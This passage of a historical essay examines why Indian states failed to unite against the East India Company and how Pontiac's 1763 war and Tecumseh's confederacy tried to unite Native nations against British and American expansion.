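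The system also worked as divide and rule. Each treaty made a ruler pay for more Company troops and forbade that ruler to negotiate with the others. Roy notes that by the later Maratha wars, tribute had left the Company's dependants unable to raise armies, even if their treaties had allowed it. A ruler could then recognise the danger but have no troops to resist it and no right to write to neighbouring rulers about it.

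### The Maratha collapse

After the fall of Mysore, the Marathas were the Company's main remaining rival, but they spent the years after 1795 fighting one another. The young Peshwa died in the autumn of 1795 without an heir. Nana and Daulat Rao Shinde, Mahadji's successor, backed rival candidates and changed sides more than once before Baji Rao II took office at the end of 1796. When Nana died in March 1800, Shinde seized his estates, and he later put a guard on Baji Rao's palace.

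Meanwhile Jaswant Rao Holkar, an illegitimate son of the Holkar family, was building an army by plundering Shinde's lands. In April 1801 Baji Rao sat at a palace window while an elephant dragged Holkar's brother Vithoji away to his death. Holkar swore revenge. That year, two years before either man fought the Company, he and Shinde were destroying each other's best troops. In June Holkar destroyed four of Shinde's European-trained battalions at Ujjain, where seven of their eleven European officers died and three were captured. In October Shinde's army defeated him at Indore and took 98 of his cannon.

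In October 1802 Holkar beat the armies of Shinde and the Peshwa, Baji Rao, outside Poona. Baji Rao sent the British resident a written undertaking to accept Company troops, then fled to the coast. Grant Duff's account shows that Baji Rao knew accepting them would bring British control. He had long wanted British protection against his own subjects without that control, and until then he had preferred to depend on Shinde rather than take a step he could not reverse. By the Treaty of Bassein, signed on 31 December 1802, he accepted at least 6,000 Company infantry, ceded land worth 26 lakh rupees a year to pay for them, and gave the Company control of his foreign relations.

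Shinde and the ruler of Nagpur, Raghuji Bhonsle, saw that the treaty threatened their own independence. They tried to persuade Holkar to join them, but he withdrew northwards and waited. When war began in August 1803, the Peshwa and the Nizam were on the Company's side, and so was the Gaekwad, the Maratha ruler of Baroda. Wellesley's government offered pay to British officers who left Maratha service, and many accepted. Shinde's French commander in the north, Pierre Perron, gave up his command in September.

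A summary of Maratha military history on eSamskriti claims that Shinde's battalions were more than a match for the British and lost because of their commanders' treachery, but this is only part of the explanation. The desertions hurt because a battalion drilled to manoeuvre under particular officers cannot easily replace them in the week of a battle. But at Assaye in September, Shinde's infantry still had several of its European officers and lost, after inflicting nearly 1,600 casualties on the army of Arthur Wellesley, the governor-general's brother. At Laswari in November, the battalions fought hard without most of these officers and lost again. Shinde and Bhonsle both made peace in December.

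Holkar went to war in 1804, four months after Shinde and the raja of Berar had stopped fighting. He killed the British officers who remained in his service and drove a Company column back to Agra with heavy losses. Early in 1805 his ally, the raja of Bharatpur, held his fortress against four British assaults. Holkar made peace at the end of that year. These successes suggest that he might have made a real difference had he joined Shinde in 1803.

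| War | Who fought the Company | Who stayed out or helped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1803 | Shinde; Bhonsle of Nagpur | Holkar waited; the Peshwa, the Gaekwad and the Nizam were with the Company |
| 1804–05 | Holkar; Bharatpur | Shinde and Bhonsle had made peace |
| 1817–18 | The Peshwa; Nagpur; Holkar's army | Shinde signed a treaty to stay out; the Gaekwad and the Nizam helped the Company |

In 1817 the Company gathered more than 100,000 men in central India to hunt bands of mounted raiders, the Pindaris. Baji Rao, who had resented his treaty for years, attacked the British at Poona on 5 November. That same day Shinde, with a British army close to his capital, agreed to stay out of the fighting. Nagpur rose three weeks later, and Holkar's army fought in December, six years after Jaswant Rao's death. The Company beat the three that fought separately. Baji Rao surrendered in June 1818, and the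 Company abolished his office and gave him a pension.

### Whether a united front could have paid for the war

Roy doubts that quarrels explain the result. He points out that Mysore under Tipu and Hyderabad under its founder did not suffer from divided leadership, and that Indian rulers were as familiar with unprincipled intrigue as the British were. This is a good answer to historians who blame feuds inside one state, but a weaker one to the claim that several firmly governed states failed to act together.

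Roy's own explanation is money. In 1764 the Company collected about £3 million in India and the Peshwa £4 million. By 1800 the Company was collecting £8 million and the Peshwa still £4 million, and by 1818 the figures were £13 million and £1.6 million. Geography was part of the reason, since Bengal yielded £52 per square mile in 1795 and the Peshwa's drier lands about £33 in 1800. Indian rulers also rewarded their commanders with rights to collect taxes, so each campaign left the rulers less revenue for the next. The Company instead gave landlords property rights that they could sell, in return for accepting its fiscal system. In the published version of the paper (2013), Roy attributes the Company's success to the combination of taxable resources, these institutional choices and its rivals' strategies.

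The Company's rivals spent about as large a share of their revenue on the military as it did. Military costs took about 80% of the Peshwa's revenue around 1780 and 81% of the Company's in the late 1790s, so total revenue mattered more than willingness to spend it. Roy doubts that the Company had the larger army in the most important battles, but a larger share of its soldiers were regulars. The Company had nearly 200,000 men by 1803, according to a book review from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

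Roy's estimates allow a rough comparison between the Company and the coalitions that never formed.

| Year | Possible coalition | Coalition's revenue (£ million) | Company's revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | The Peshwa, Mysore, Hyderabad | 8–10 | 6–8 |
| 1817 | The Peshwa, Shinde, Holkar, Nagpur | about 6 | about 13 |

The coalition figure for 1790 is the sum of the Peshwa's £4 million, Tipu's £2.8 million and a guess for Hyderabad, which falls between its revenues of £1.5 million in 1853 and £2.8 million in the 1700s. The Company's figure is also a guess, based on £5.8 million from Bengal in 1795 and £8 million from all its territories in 1800. For 1817, the table uses the generous assumption that the other three Maratha rulers each collected as much as the Peshwa's £1.6 million.

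On these figures, a united front in 1790 could have matched the Company's spending and perhaps exceeded it. Instead, Tipu faced the combined revenues of the other three, which were more than four times his own. By 1817 even a complete Maratha alliance would have had about half the Company's income. Uniting would no longer have given the Company's rivals enough resources to match it, partly because it had taken their land one at a time in the intervening years.

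Even in 1790, revenue equal to the Company's would not have guaranteed victory. The ruler of Awadh, the exiled ruler of Bengal and the Mughal emperor had fought together at Buxar in 1764 and lost to a much smaller Company army. Three treasuries are also harder to direct than one, and much of an Indian state's revenue never reached its central government.

Lenders could have favored either the Company or its Indian enemies. The Company could not pay for its wars from income, and its interest-bearing debt rose from 120% of a year's revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809. It raised 90% of its war finance in India, in the same money market as its enemies. Lenders had reasons to prefer the Company. Roy, quoted in a review in Open, argues that many Indians wanted the British to secure power because they did not trust other Indians, and merchants moved their capital to the Company's ports. But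 because the Company owed three years' revenue, it depended on its lenders' confidence, and an Indian league that held together through two or three campaigns might have made them nervous. Such a league would have had to win quickly, because the Indian states were giving away their tax rights to keep fighting.

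## Uniting many peoples without a common state: Neolin and Pontiac in 1763

Nobody around the Great Lakes or in the Ohio valley in 1763 could order an army into the field, as the Peshwa and the Nizam each could. The Ottawas, Ojibwas, Potawatomis, Hurons, Delawares, Shawnees and Senecas lived in largely self-governing villages, where chiefs led by persuasion and none could speak for a whole nation. One group of Ottawas might go to war while another denounced the war. Yet in about five weeks that spring, warriors from at least nine nations captured eight British forts.

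### One European power instead of two

Until 1760, a village with a grievance against one European power could turn to another. In 1747 a Huron chief named Orontony, angry at the rising price of French goods, plotted against the French at Detroit. When the plot failed, he moved his followers to the Ohio valley to be nearer the English, as Louis Chevrette recounts in the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Pontiac*. That choice ended when the French surrendered Canada in 1760. In the Treaty of Paris of February 1763, France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi. According to America in Class (2012), nobody invited the Native nations to take part.

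The French had given chiefs guns, powder and clothing, which the chiefs shared out among their people. The Journal of the American Revolution's *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* describes such gifts as "a kind of tribute" for permission to occupy Native land. General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander-in-chief, regarded them as bribes and was under pressure to save money. From 1761 he cut the gifts and restricted sales of powder. The Cherokees had just lost a war against the British for lack of powder, and Amherst hoped a shortage would prevent other uprisings. By the spring of 1762 the nations around Detroit were seriously short of the powder and lead they needed for hunting. Sir William Johnson, who managed British relations with the northern nations, urged Amherst to return to the French practice, but Amherst refused.

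Amherst's policy helped unite the peoples he wanted to weaken, because the shortages and insults reached all of them at about the same time. Settlers had already pushed Delawares and Shawnees off land in the east, but few settlers had reached the Great Lakes, and the Ottawas might have seen the loss of land as someone else's problem.

In *War under Heaven* (2002), the historian Gregory Evans Dowd argues that the nations resented this treatment more than they resented the squatters. In his review of the book, *A Redesigned Pontiac for the Twenty-First Century*, Timothy Shannon notes that Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) also stresses Britain's failure to take over the French role in diplomacy. Dowd gives religion a larger part in the decision to fight than White does.

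### Neolin's teaching and Pontiac's version

Neolin, a Delaware prophet from the Ohio country, began preaching in about 1761 after a vision of the Master of Life, the creator. Robert Navarre, a French notary at Detroit, gives a long version in *An Account of Neolin's Prophetic Vision*, reporting it as Pontiac, an Ottawa war chief, told it in council.

In this version the Master of Life asks why Native people allow whites on land he made for them. He says they once lived by the bow and arrow and "had no need of gun or powder". Because they became wicked, he drove the game deep into the forest, and they had to depend on Europeans for food. If they drink less, keep to one wife, pray and stop fighting one another, he will send the animals back. He also tells them to drive out the British, "those dogs clothed in red".

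Neolin was right that dependence on European goods was a danger, since people who buy their powder from an enemy can fight him only until their stocks run out. His remedy, giving up those goods, was much harder to carry out. A village that gave up its guns would go hungry while its hunters relearned the bow, and if its neighbours kept theirs, it would also be at their mercy. The Master of Life's command to stop fighting one another was more immediately useful, because Ottawas could obey it without accepting the authority of a Delaware chief.

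Pontiac's version made an exception for the French, whom the Master of Life says he loves and will allow to stay. Chevrette writes that Neolin himself urged people to avoid all contact with whites, so Pontiac probably added the exception. He had a motive to do so, because he needed food from the French farmers around Detroit and hoped that French troops would return. But the exception may instead have come from Navarre, who was French, or from one of the translators, since America in Class traces the text from Delaware through Ottawa and French into English.

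Pontiac's war speech appears in Empire and American Religion's *Journal of Pontiac's Conspiracy* (2026), a teaching edition of the French account. In it, he complained that British goods cost twice as much as French ones and wore out quickly, and that the British refused credit for the winter hunt. He wanted a better supplier, though Neolin had wanted his people to stop needing such goods. Pontiac's plan was more practical for a war that summer, but it relied on France.

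Pontiac and his council had now recognised the threat, but they still had to persuade other villages to fight.

### How the war spread

A war plan that needed many nations had to be shared with many people, any of whom could reveal it. Messengers carried proposals for war on belts of wampum, or shell beads. The Senecas had been sending war belts since 1761, but that June people at Detroit told the British commander about the plan. Another Seneca belt passed through the Delawares and Shawnees and reached the Miamis in March 1763, where the commander of Fort Miami got hold of it.

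On 27 April 1763 Pontiac met about 460 warriors near Detroit. He sent belts to Ojibwas, Ottawas and Mississaugas farther away but did not wait for their replies. Although he kept his first step local, an informer warned Major Henry Gladwin, the commander of Fort Detroit. When Pontiac entered on 7 May with about 300 men carrying hidden weapons, he found the whole garrison under arms and gave no signal to attack. Two days later he began a siege.

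Villages that had hesitated to accept a war belt now knew that others were already fighting. As in a stag hunt, where joining makes sense only if enough others join, this news was better assurance than a promise. By 9 June about 870 warriors were besieging Detroit, and other forts had begun to fall. Some of the dates and garrison figures below are approximate.

| Fort | Date in 1763 | Attackers | Garrison | What happened |
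|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandusky | 16 May | Hurons | 15 | They entered for a supposed council |
| St Joseph | 25 May | Potawatomis | 15 | They used the same trick |
| Miami | 27 May | Miamis | 10 | They lured out the commander and shot him |
| Ouiatenon | 1 June | Weas, Kickapoos, Mascoutens | 20 | They seized soldiers at a council |
| Michilimackinac | 2 or 4 June | Ojibwas | 35 | They rushed the gate during a ball game |
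| Venango | 16 June | Senecas | 12 | They killed the whole garrison |
| Le Boeuf | 18 June | Probably Senecas | 12 | Most of the garrison escaped |
| Presque Isle | 19–21 June | Ottawas, Ojibwas, Hurons, Senecas | 30–60 | It surrendered after two days |

Together these eight forts held only about 150 to 180 soldiers, not many more than Detroit alone. Amherst had some 8,000 troops in North America but had stationed only about 500 in the region, because he thought its people incapable of serious resistance. The early victories therefore owed much to Britain's failure to recognize the threat.

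Francis Parkman, whose 1851 history made the war famous, portrayed the attacks as Pontiac's master plan. That is doubtful, since most of the Ohio nations joined nearly a month after the siege of Detroit began. Shannon leaves open whether the attacks were a coordinated offensive. Pontiac's belts helped bring in distant nations, but the war seems to have spread from one success to the next without a common timetable.

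Some nations joined under pressure. The captors at Ouiatenon apologised to the British commander and told him that other nations had obliged them to act. Near Detroit, Pontiac used threats to bring in 60 Christian Hurons whose priest had advised them to stay neutral. The Potawatomis later told Gladwin that the Ottawas had forced them into the war, though people asking for peace have good reason to say this whether or not it is true. The Potawatomis broke with Pontiac on 6 July, and a band of Hurons who had joined willingly also broke with him. Pontiac could not hold either group, and Gladwin could negotiate with each separately.

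### Why Detroit, Fort Pitt and Niagara held

British ships could reach Detroit by river. At the end of May, Ottawas ambushed a supply convoy on Lake Erie and captured 46 of its 96 men, but Pontiac could not stop two armed ships from bringing food and ammunition later that summer. In late July, 260 more soldiers arrived. They marched out to surprise Pontiac's camp and suffered a bloody defeat, but Pontiac still could not take the fort.

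Pontiac had several times as many men as the original garrison and could perhaps have stormed Detroit before reinforcements arrived. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, the besiegers belonged to small bands that regarded no warrior as expendable. An estimate from 1736 gives the Ottawas at Detroit about 200 warriors in a community of 800 to 1,000 people. If a hundred men had died in an assault, a village of that size would have lost half its fighters and hunters, while every other nation would have shared the benefit. This was a collective-action problem, and the nations had no common government to spread the losses or support the widows.

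Fort Pitt, at present-day Pittsburgh, had 16 cannon and about 230 defenders. Delawares, Shawnees and Senecas attacked it in June and again in late July. On 1 August most of them left to intercept Colonel Henry Bouquet, who was approaching with 460 men. They inflicted heavy losses on him at Bushy Run, but he reached the fort. Nobody assaulted Fort Niagara, although in September at least 300 warriors ambushed a supply train on the nearby portage and killed more than 70 men, the deadliest British defeat of the war.

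The attackers could not make powder or shot. In late May, just before the fighting reached Fort Pitt, Delaware warriors hurried to a British store there to trade skins for both. Once the war began, they had to rely on the stocks they had, what they captured and whatever French traders would supply.

Food also became a problem. Pontiac took provisions from French farmers, which turned many of them against him, and then asked them to let Native women plant corn in their fields. In October most of his remaining Ojibwa and Ottawa followers left for their winter hunting grounds. If they had stayed at Detroit, their families would have lacked meat to eat and skins to trade.

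The French commander in the Illinois country, Neyon de Villiers, had already declined to send troops. On 29 October his messenger brought confirmation that France and Britain were at peace, and two days later Pontiac asked Gladwin for peace. French residents then sold the garrison 8,000 pounds of wheat. The British had been badly short of food too, so a besieging force with supplies for the winter might still have taken Detroit.

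Pontiac visited Neyon in April 1764 to ask again for help, and the Shawnee leader Charlot Kaské appealed to the French at New Orleans the following winter. Neither got any, because France had signed the peace and had nothing to gain by breaking it for them.

With better coordination, the nations could probably have expelled the British for a season, since about 3,500 warriors fought during the war and the British had so few soldiers in the region at the start. Holding the region would have been harder. In 1764 the British sent two columns west, each with more than 1,100 men, and the nations had no dependable source of powder for another long war. Even if they had united, they would probably have lacked the means to keep the British out.

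### The smallpox blankets

By 16 June 1763 smallpox had broken out inside Fort Pitt, and its commander, Captain Simeon Ecuyer, had built a hospital for the sick. On 24 June two Delaware leaders, Turtle's Heart and Mamaltee, came to urge the British to leave. *William Trent's Journal, 1763* records that the British gave them two blankets and a handkerchief from that hospital, and adds, "I hope it will have the desired effect."

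In a 2000 article, the historian Elizabeth Fenn cites an invoice from Trent's firm that puts the intention beyond doubt. The firm charged the army for replacing items taken "to Convey the Smallpox to the Indians". Ecuyer certified the purpose, and General Thomas Gage, Amherst's successor, approved payment.

As far as the surviving papers show, Amherst did not order the gift. In a postscript to a letter of 7 July, two weeks after it was given, he proposed spreading smallpox. Bouquet replied on 13 July that he would try to do so with blankets, and Amherst approved three days later. No known document records a second attempt.

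The effect is much less certain. Gershom Hicks, who escaped from captivity in April 1764, said that smallpox had raged since the previous spring. He thought it had killed 30 or 40 Mingoes (Senecas and others living in the Ohio country), as many Delawares and some Shawnees. Killbuck, a Delaware leader, later told Johnson that sickness had killed 149 Shawnee men in three months. Fenn finds the timing suggestive but accepts that the disease may have had several sources. Another captive traced it to a raid on infected settlers in Pennsylvania, and Hicks's account is consistent with an outbreak that began before the gift.

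Kiger (2018), in *Did Colonists Give Infected Blankets to Native Americans as Biological Warfare?*, quotes the historian Philip Ranlet, who thinks the scheme failed, since Trent would have boasted of it if it had worked. This is weak evidence, as Trent could not easily have known who fell ill in distant villages. Both Delaware leaders returned for talks on 22 July, apparently in good health, which is stronger evidence of failure. On Fenn's timetable for the disease, a man infected on 24 June would have developed a rash by about 10 July. But the two men may have been immune, and they could have passed the blankets to someone else.

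Contaminated cloth can spread smallpox, though *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* notes that investigators rarely found it to be the source during the eradication campaign. The attempt is certain, but nobody can show that the blankets infected anyone. Whatever its source, smallpox weakened the Ohio nations, but it did not end the siege, which continued for more than five weeks after the gift.

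### What the war gained

About 400 British soldiers died in the fighting, along with at least 200 warriors. Figures for civilians are poor, and Dowd dismisses as a wild guess a common estimate that 2,000 settlers were killed or captured.

The nations ended the war on different terms. In 1764 the Senecas gave up the Niagara portage, and the Ohio nations had to return more than 200 captives and provide hostages. Pontiac did better farther west, in country that British troops had trouble reaching. In 1765 he made peace on condition that taking over the French forts did not entitle Britain to own or colonise the country, because the French had been only tenants there. In July 1766 he and other western chiefs signed a final treaty at Oswego that required no land, prisoners or hostages from them.

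The war also helped to end Amherst's policy. London recalled him in August 1763, and his successors returned to diplomacy and presents. White sees this as a partial victory, in which the nations forced Britain to rebuild an alliance on the French model. Dowd thinks Britain gave up on the war without settling its causes. White's account fits the councils of 1765 and 1766 well, but Dowd's explains better why fighting returned, since presents did not stop settlers.

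Even the new diplomacy could divide people. At Oswego, Johnson had Pontiac speak for all the western chiefs, who were already jealous over a rumour that he would receive a British captain's pay. Pontiac's own village later banished him, and a Peoria man killed him in 1769.

The best-known gain was the Royal Proclamation of 7 October 1763, which forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. British officials were already working on it before they heard of the rising, and they issued it during the siege of Detroit, nearly two years before Pontiac made peace. Empire and American Religion presents this pledge as the way Britain negotiated an end to the war, which does not fit these dates. The war sped up the Proclamation and strengthened the case for keeping settlers out, but Britain would probably have drawn some boundary anyway.

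The boundary held back land speculators more than settlers, who crossed it with little interference from the army. In 1768 Johnson moved it west by buying land south of the Ohio River from the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy that included the Senecas. The Shawnees hunted on that land and had not agreed to sell it. In 1783 Britain ceded the whole region south of the Great Lakes to the United States. In Canada, the Proclamation's recognition of Native land rights still carries legal weight.

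## Holding a union together under attack: Tecumseh and Tenskwatawa, 1805–1813

When the Haudenosaunee sold the Shawnees' hunting grounds in 1768, the Shawnees could not stop the sale. Tecumseh, a Shawnee war leader born around that year, spent the last part of his life trying to prevent such sales. He and his younger brother Tenskwatawa, a prophet, believed that Native peoples were losing the country north of the Ohio River through separate treaties with separate chiefs. They held that the land belonged to all the nations in common, so none could sell any of it without the consent of the rest.

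The Mohawk leader Joseph Brant had already argued for this idea in 1783, at a council that Tecumseh attended at about fifteen. A confederacy of Ohio nations then fought for the land, and in November 1791 its warriors killed nearly 700 American soldiers in one battle. American Indian magazine's *Tecumseh's War* recounts that President Washington responded by quadrupling defence spending. In 1794 a better American army beat the confederacy at Fallen Timbers, where Tecumseh fought, and the next year the United States took about two-thirds of Ohio through the Treaty of Greenville.

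### The Treaty of Fort Wayne

William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, made the land purchase that turned the brothers' doctrine into a cause. In July 1809 he was ordered to gather the chiefs of every nation that had, or pretended to have, a claim to the land, and to pay no more than the usual rate. His secretary's journal of the talks at Fort Wayne that September, printed in the Indiana Historical Collections, records the bargaining day by day.

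Harrison mainly wanted land on the Wabash River that the United States had recognised as Miami property in 1805. The Miamis had resolved the previous autumn to sell no more land, and on 24 September they refused to sell any of it. The Potawatomis were poor and had a weak claim to the land, so they stood to gain from a sale and pressed for one. Two days after the Miamis refused, the Potawatomis renounced their friendship with them and raised a war cry. Harrison told both sides that "the consent of the whole is necessary", meaning the nations he had invited.

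After Harrison persuaded the Potawatomis to end the quarrel, the Miamis asked for two dollars an acre, the price the United States charged its own citizens for land, and then offered only a small tract away from the Wabash. Harrison threatened to end the talks. At sunrise on 30 September he went to the camp of the Miami chiefs who were still holding out, promised to settle their old grievances, and told them he regarded them as the nation's true representatives. He also assured them the Potawatomis would sign only as allies, with no right to the land. The Miami chiefs signed that day.

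Oklahoma State University's text of the *Treaty with the Delawares, Etc., 1809* shows the marks of 24 chiefs: ten Potawatomi, six Miami, five Delaware and three Eel River Miami. No Shawnee signed. The Weas gave Harrison their consent in October and the Kickapoos in December. By then, refusing would have meant opposing their neighbours as well as him.

He first estimated the purchase at more than 2.5 million acres and later at 2.9 million, for less than two cents an acre. The State of Indiana's introduction to the *Treaty with the Delawares etc 1809* puts the immediate cost at about a third of a cent an acre. Most of the price was in annuities, which totaled roughly $2,850 a year for all the nations, or a tenth of a cent an acre. At two dollars an acre, the land would have cost $5.8 million.

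The annuities also had a political use. Harrison wrote that the Potawatomis' payment would be another tie binding "this numerous and warlike Tribe to the United States". He also understood that quarrels between Native nations were useful to him. A year later he criticised former president Jefferson for telling his agents to keep the peace among the nations, because tranquillity between them would always be "a sure indication of war against us".

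One article of the treaty forbade the Miamis and Delawares to sell land on the White River without each other's consent. The brothers wanted every nation to have that veto, including those that Harrison could not win over with goods.

### Tecumseh's answer, and how much of it he said

Tecumseh came to Vincennes, the territorial capital, in August 1810 with about 70 warriors. He told Harrison that giving each nation its own tract was a way to make them fight one another. He and his brother meant to take power away from the village chiefs, since "it is they who sell our land to the Americans". He said a great council would judge the men who had signed the Treaty of Fort Wayne, and that Harrison would share responsibility for their deaths if he kept the land.

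Harrison replied that the Wabash lands belonged to the nations that had lived there since white people first came to America. This view served his interests, but others shared it. The principal Wea chief had told him several times that the Shawnees had no right to interfere, and had promised to say so in front of Tecumseh, but kept silent on the day. The Miamis also had reason to dislike Tecumseh's doctrine. The United States had at least recognised their title, while Tecumseh, whose own village stood on their land, maintained that it belonged equally to Ottawas and Winnebagos.

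His threat worked for a while, and the union delayed settlement without fighting a battle. Harrison warned the surveyor-general that his men could not safely mark out the purchase. A year later he complained to Washington that buyers were still waiting with their money, among them a North Carolinian with $20,000.

The main record of the speech is a transcript by a man Harrison employed, who worked from the words of the interpreter Joseph Barron. Harrison called Barron's knowledge of Native languages unrivalled, but Barron's English was bad. A Vincennes newspaper report, reprinted in the Lexington Kentucky Gazette, agrees with the transcript on the common ownership of land, the need for everyone's consent and the threats against the sellers. Its editor had talked to Harrison, so the report is only a partial check on the transcript.

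Tecumseh's most famous line, in which he asks why not sell the air and the clouds as well as the earth, is much more doubtful. *Tecumseh’s Speeches to Governor William Harrison and General Henry Procter* (Smith, 2021) quotes it from a version dated 11 August, the day before Tecumseh reached Vincennes, according to Harrison. The line is not in the transcript of 20 and 21 August. The Historical Society of Pennsylvania points out that an equally famous speech to the Osages comes only from John Dunn Hunter, who wrote it down from memory more than ten years later. Tecumseh's demands are well documented, but other people may have written much of the eloquent language attributed to him.

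### Building the union

The union began as a religious revival. In April 1805 Tenskwatawa, then a heavy drinker with a poor reputation, fell into a trance and woke and described a vision of heaven and hell. He drew on the teaching of Neolin, whose message Pontiac had used in 1763, and told people to give up whiskey and American goods. He said the Great Serpent, not the Master of Life, had made the Americans. Like Neolin, he preached to people of every nation.

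Historians disagree about which brother mattered more. R. David Edmunds holds that Tenskwatawa led the movement until about 1809 and that white writers later gave Tecumseh the credit because they found him easier to admire. Peter Cozzens, in *Tecumseh and the Prophet* (2020), treats them as partners. Edmunds is probably right about the early years, since outsiders usually called Tecumseh "the Prophet's brother" until the Fort Wayne purchase gave him a political cause.

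In 1808 the brothers moved from Ohio to a new town, which Americans called Prophetstown, near where the Wabash and Tippecanoe rivers meet. Shawnees, Potawatomis, Kickapoos, Winnebagos, Sauks, Ottawas, Wyandots and Iowas lived there together. *American Indian* magazine puts the population at nearly 3,000, and the highest estimates for the surrounding area reach 6,000. Adam Jortner, in *The Gods of Prophetstown* (2011), argues that the town was in effect an independent city-state.

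The union was poorly supplied. In the summer of 1808, hundreds of Tenskwatawa's followers arrived at Vincennes starving, and Harrison fed them. In June 1811, fifteen men came from Prophetstown to have rifles and tomahawks repaired, and Harrison refused. Gun repair was one of the few kinds of help Tecumseh had asked him for the year before. The British in Canada supplied some arms. An American agent reported in August 1810 that about a hundred Sauks had returned from the British with 47 rifles, some muskets, and plenty of powder and lead. These supplies were useful for a raid but fell far short of what a long war would need.

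Many Native leaders opposed the brothers, and some saw the danger just as clearly. Black Hoof, the Shawnee chief at Wapakoneta in Ohio, wanted to secure a permanent homeland by adopting some American customs and staying on good terms with the government. Most Ohio Shawnees followed him. Little Turtle, the Miami chief who had commanded the 1791 victory, helped Harrison get his 1809 treaty. Both men had already seen one confederacy lose. Black Hoof's policy kept his people in Ohio until the early 1830s, when the United States removed them anyway.

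The brothers also wanted chiefs to give up their authority as well as land sales. An old Winnebago chief at Prophetstown tearfully told a young Iowa visitor that the warriors had stripped him and the other village chiefs of their authority. The visitor was Harrison's paid informant, but Tecumseh had announced the same policy openly. A chief who joined would lose his annuity and his office, and some chiefs had good reason to fear for their lives. Those threats may have stopped some sales, but they also gave men such as Winamac, the Potawatomi chief who had pushed hardest for the treaty, a strong reason to stay close to Harrison.

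### The southern journey

On 5 August 1811 Tecumseh left Vincennes with 20 men to recruit the nations of the South. He had told Harrison where he was going and asked him to leave the disputed land unsettled until he returned in the spring. Two days later Harrison wrote to the secretary of war that Tecumseh's absence "affords a most favorable opportunity for breaking up his Confederacy". John Sugden, in *Tecumseh: A Life* (1997), calls Tecumseh's openness a serious mistake.

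Tecumseh travelled about 3,000 miles in six months, but the Choctaws and Chickasaws refused to join his union. Nobody recorded their debates at the time, and the long speech later writers attributed to the Choctaw chief Pushmataha is no better attested than Tecumseh's to the Osages. Their circumstances explain the refusal well enough. The Choctaws lived some 500 miles from Prophetstown, too far for northern warriors to help them, while Tennessee, with about 260,000 people, was close by. They relied on American traders for powder and cloth, and their southern allies would have been the Creeks, their old enemies.

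Joining would therefore have put the Choctaws in immediate danger and only slightly improved their odds. In Park and Tegmark's model of when alliances are worthwhile, a far-sighted ruler would also refuse on those terms. The Choctaws could see the American threat and still conclude that this union would not protect them from it.

The Creeks, Tecumseh's mother's people by some accounts, split. A faction called the Red Sticks took up his cause and by 1813 was fighting both the United States and other Creeks. In March 1814 Andrew Jackson's army, which included Cherokee and Creek allies, killed about 800 Red Sticks at Horseshoe Bend. Jackson then took more than 20 million acres, some of it from Creeks who had fought beside him. By refusing Tecumseh, the Choctaws kept a homeland in Mississippi for nearly twenty more years, until a treaty of 1830 forced them out.

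### Tippecanoe

Tecumseh could not restrain all his supporters while he was preparing for war. During the summer of 1811, Potawatomis stole horses and killed settlers in the Illinois country, and the American governors of Illinois and Indiana demanded action. Harrison suspected that the raiders had gone further than Tenskwatawa intended. The American Battlefield Trust's *1812* reports that Tecumseh, speaking to other leaders in June 1812, blamed Potawatomi skirmishes for bringing Harrison's army down on his town. He had reason to shift the blame, but Harrison's letters support his account. An alliance with no common government has to keep its members from starting a war too early, as well as from leaving the alliance.

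President Madison wanted peace if possible, and Harrison's orders allowed him to attack only if absolutely necessary. Harrison marched from Vincennes on 26 September with about 1,000 men and camped near Prophetstown on 6 November. Tenskwatawa's warriors attacked the camp before dawn the next day.

Harrison guessed that at least 600 warriors took part but admitted that he had no firm information. He reported 188 casualties in his own force, 62 of whom had died by the time his staff compiled the list. The warriors left 36 to 40 dead on the field and carried others away. They withdrew and abandoned the town, and on 8 November the Americans burned it along with large stores of grain.

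Harrison reported a complete victory and predicted no further hostilities. American Indian magazine calls the fighting "something of a draw" but says it ruined Tenskwatawa's reputation and shattered Tecumseh's plan. The story that Tecumseh threatened to kill his brother comes from Drake's *Life of Tecumseh, and of His Brother the Prophet*. Drake heard it ten years after the battle. Gregory Evans Dowd, in *A Spirited Resistance* (1992), and Jortner doubt that Tenskwatawa fell into disgrace and trace such stories to Harrison's allies.

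Later events support their view. Killings on the frontier increased that winter and spring. By June 1812 as many as 800 warriors had gathered at the rebuilt town, more than Harrison thought he had fought there, and Tecumseh's allies across the region numbered about 3,500. The loss of the grain probably hurt the union more than the loss of men, because it forced people to look elsewhere for food.

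### The alliance with Britain

Tecumseh did not trust the British. In 1794 a British garrison had shut its gates against warriors retreating from Fallen Timbers. In 1810 he told Harrison that many of his people's young men had died because the British drew them into war against the Americans, and that if the British offered him powder and a tomahawk, he would "take the powder and refuse the Tomhawk". When he visited Fort Malden, the British post across the river from Detroit, that November, the officers urged restraint and promised nothing.

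The United States declared war on Britain in June 1812. Britain had few soldiers in the west and could not hold Upper Canada, roughly the south of modern Ontario, without Native help, while Tecumseh needed food, powder and cannon from the British. The American general William Hull crossed into Canada with about 2,000 men. Tecumseh's warriors attacked his supply line and captured letters in which he revealed his fear of being cut off. Hull retreated to Detroit, and on 16 August he surrendered the fort to Major-General Isaac Brock, who had some 530 of Tecumseh's warriors with him.

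Brock died in battle in October. In the spring of 1813, his successor in the west, Henry Procter, failed to take Fort Meigs in Ohio, where Harrison's men had dug in behind earthworks. On 10 September an American squadron captured the British squadron on Lake Erie, cutting the route that brought food and ammunition to Fort Malden.

Procter decided to retreat. Tecumseh compared him to a fat dog that carries its tail on its back but drops it between its legs and runs when frightened. Smith blames British incompetence for much of the campaign's failure, and a court-martial later suspended Procter for six months. Procter managed the retreat badly, but he could not have supplied an army at Fort Malden for long without control of the lake. A British general could give up the Detroit River and defend Canada farther east, but the warriors and their families would be leaving the country they had joined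 the war to keep.

Harrison caught up with them on the Thames River on 5 October. He had more than 3,000 men, against perhaps 800 British soldiers and 500 warriors. The British line broke almost at once. Tecumseh and his men fought on, and he died in the battle. The Ottawa leader Naiwash later said of the nations that had followed Tecumseh, "we do not listen to one another". Harrison had written in 1811 that only Tecumseh's talents held such a mixed force together, and the union now had nobody who could replace him.

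### The state that Britain proposed and dropped

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Tecumseh's Indigenous Confederacy* explains that Tecumseh wanted one central council to make all treaties, so that the nations would deal with the United States as a foreign power. They needed a strong ally to back this claim. Britain had its own reasons to help, as its officials had considered since the American Revolution whether a Native "buffer state" between the Ohio River and the Great Lakes would shield Canada from invasion.

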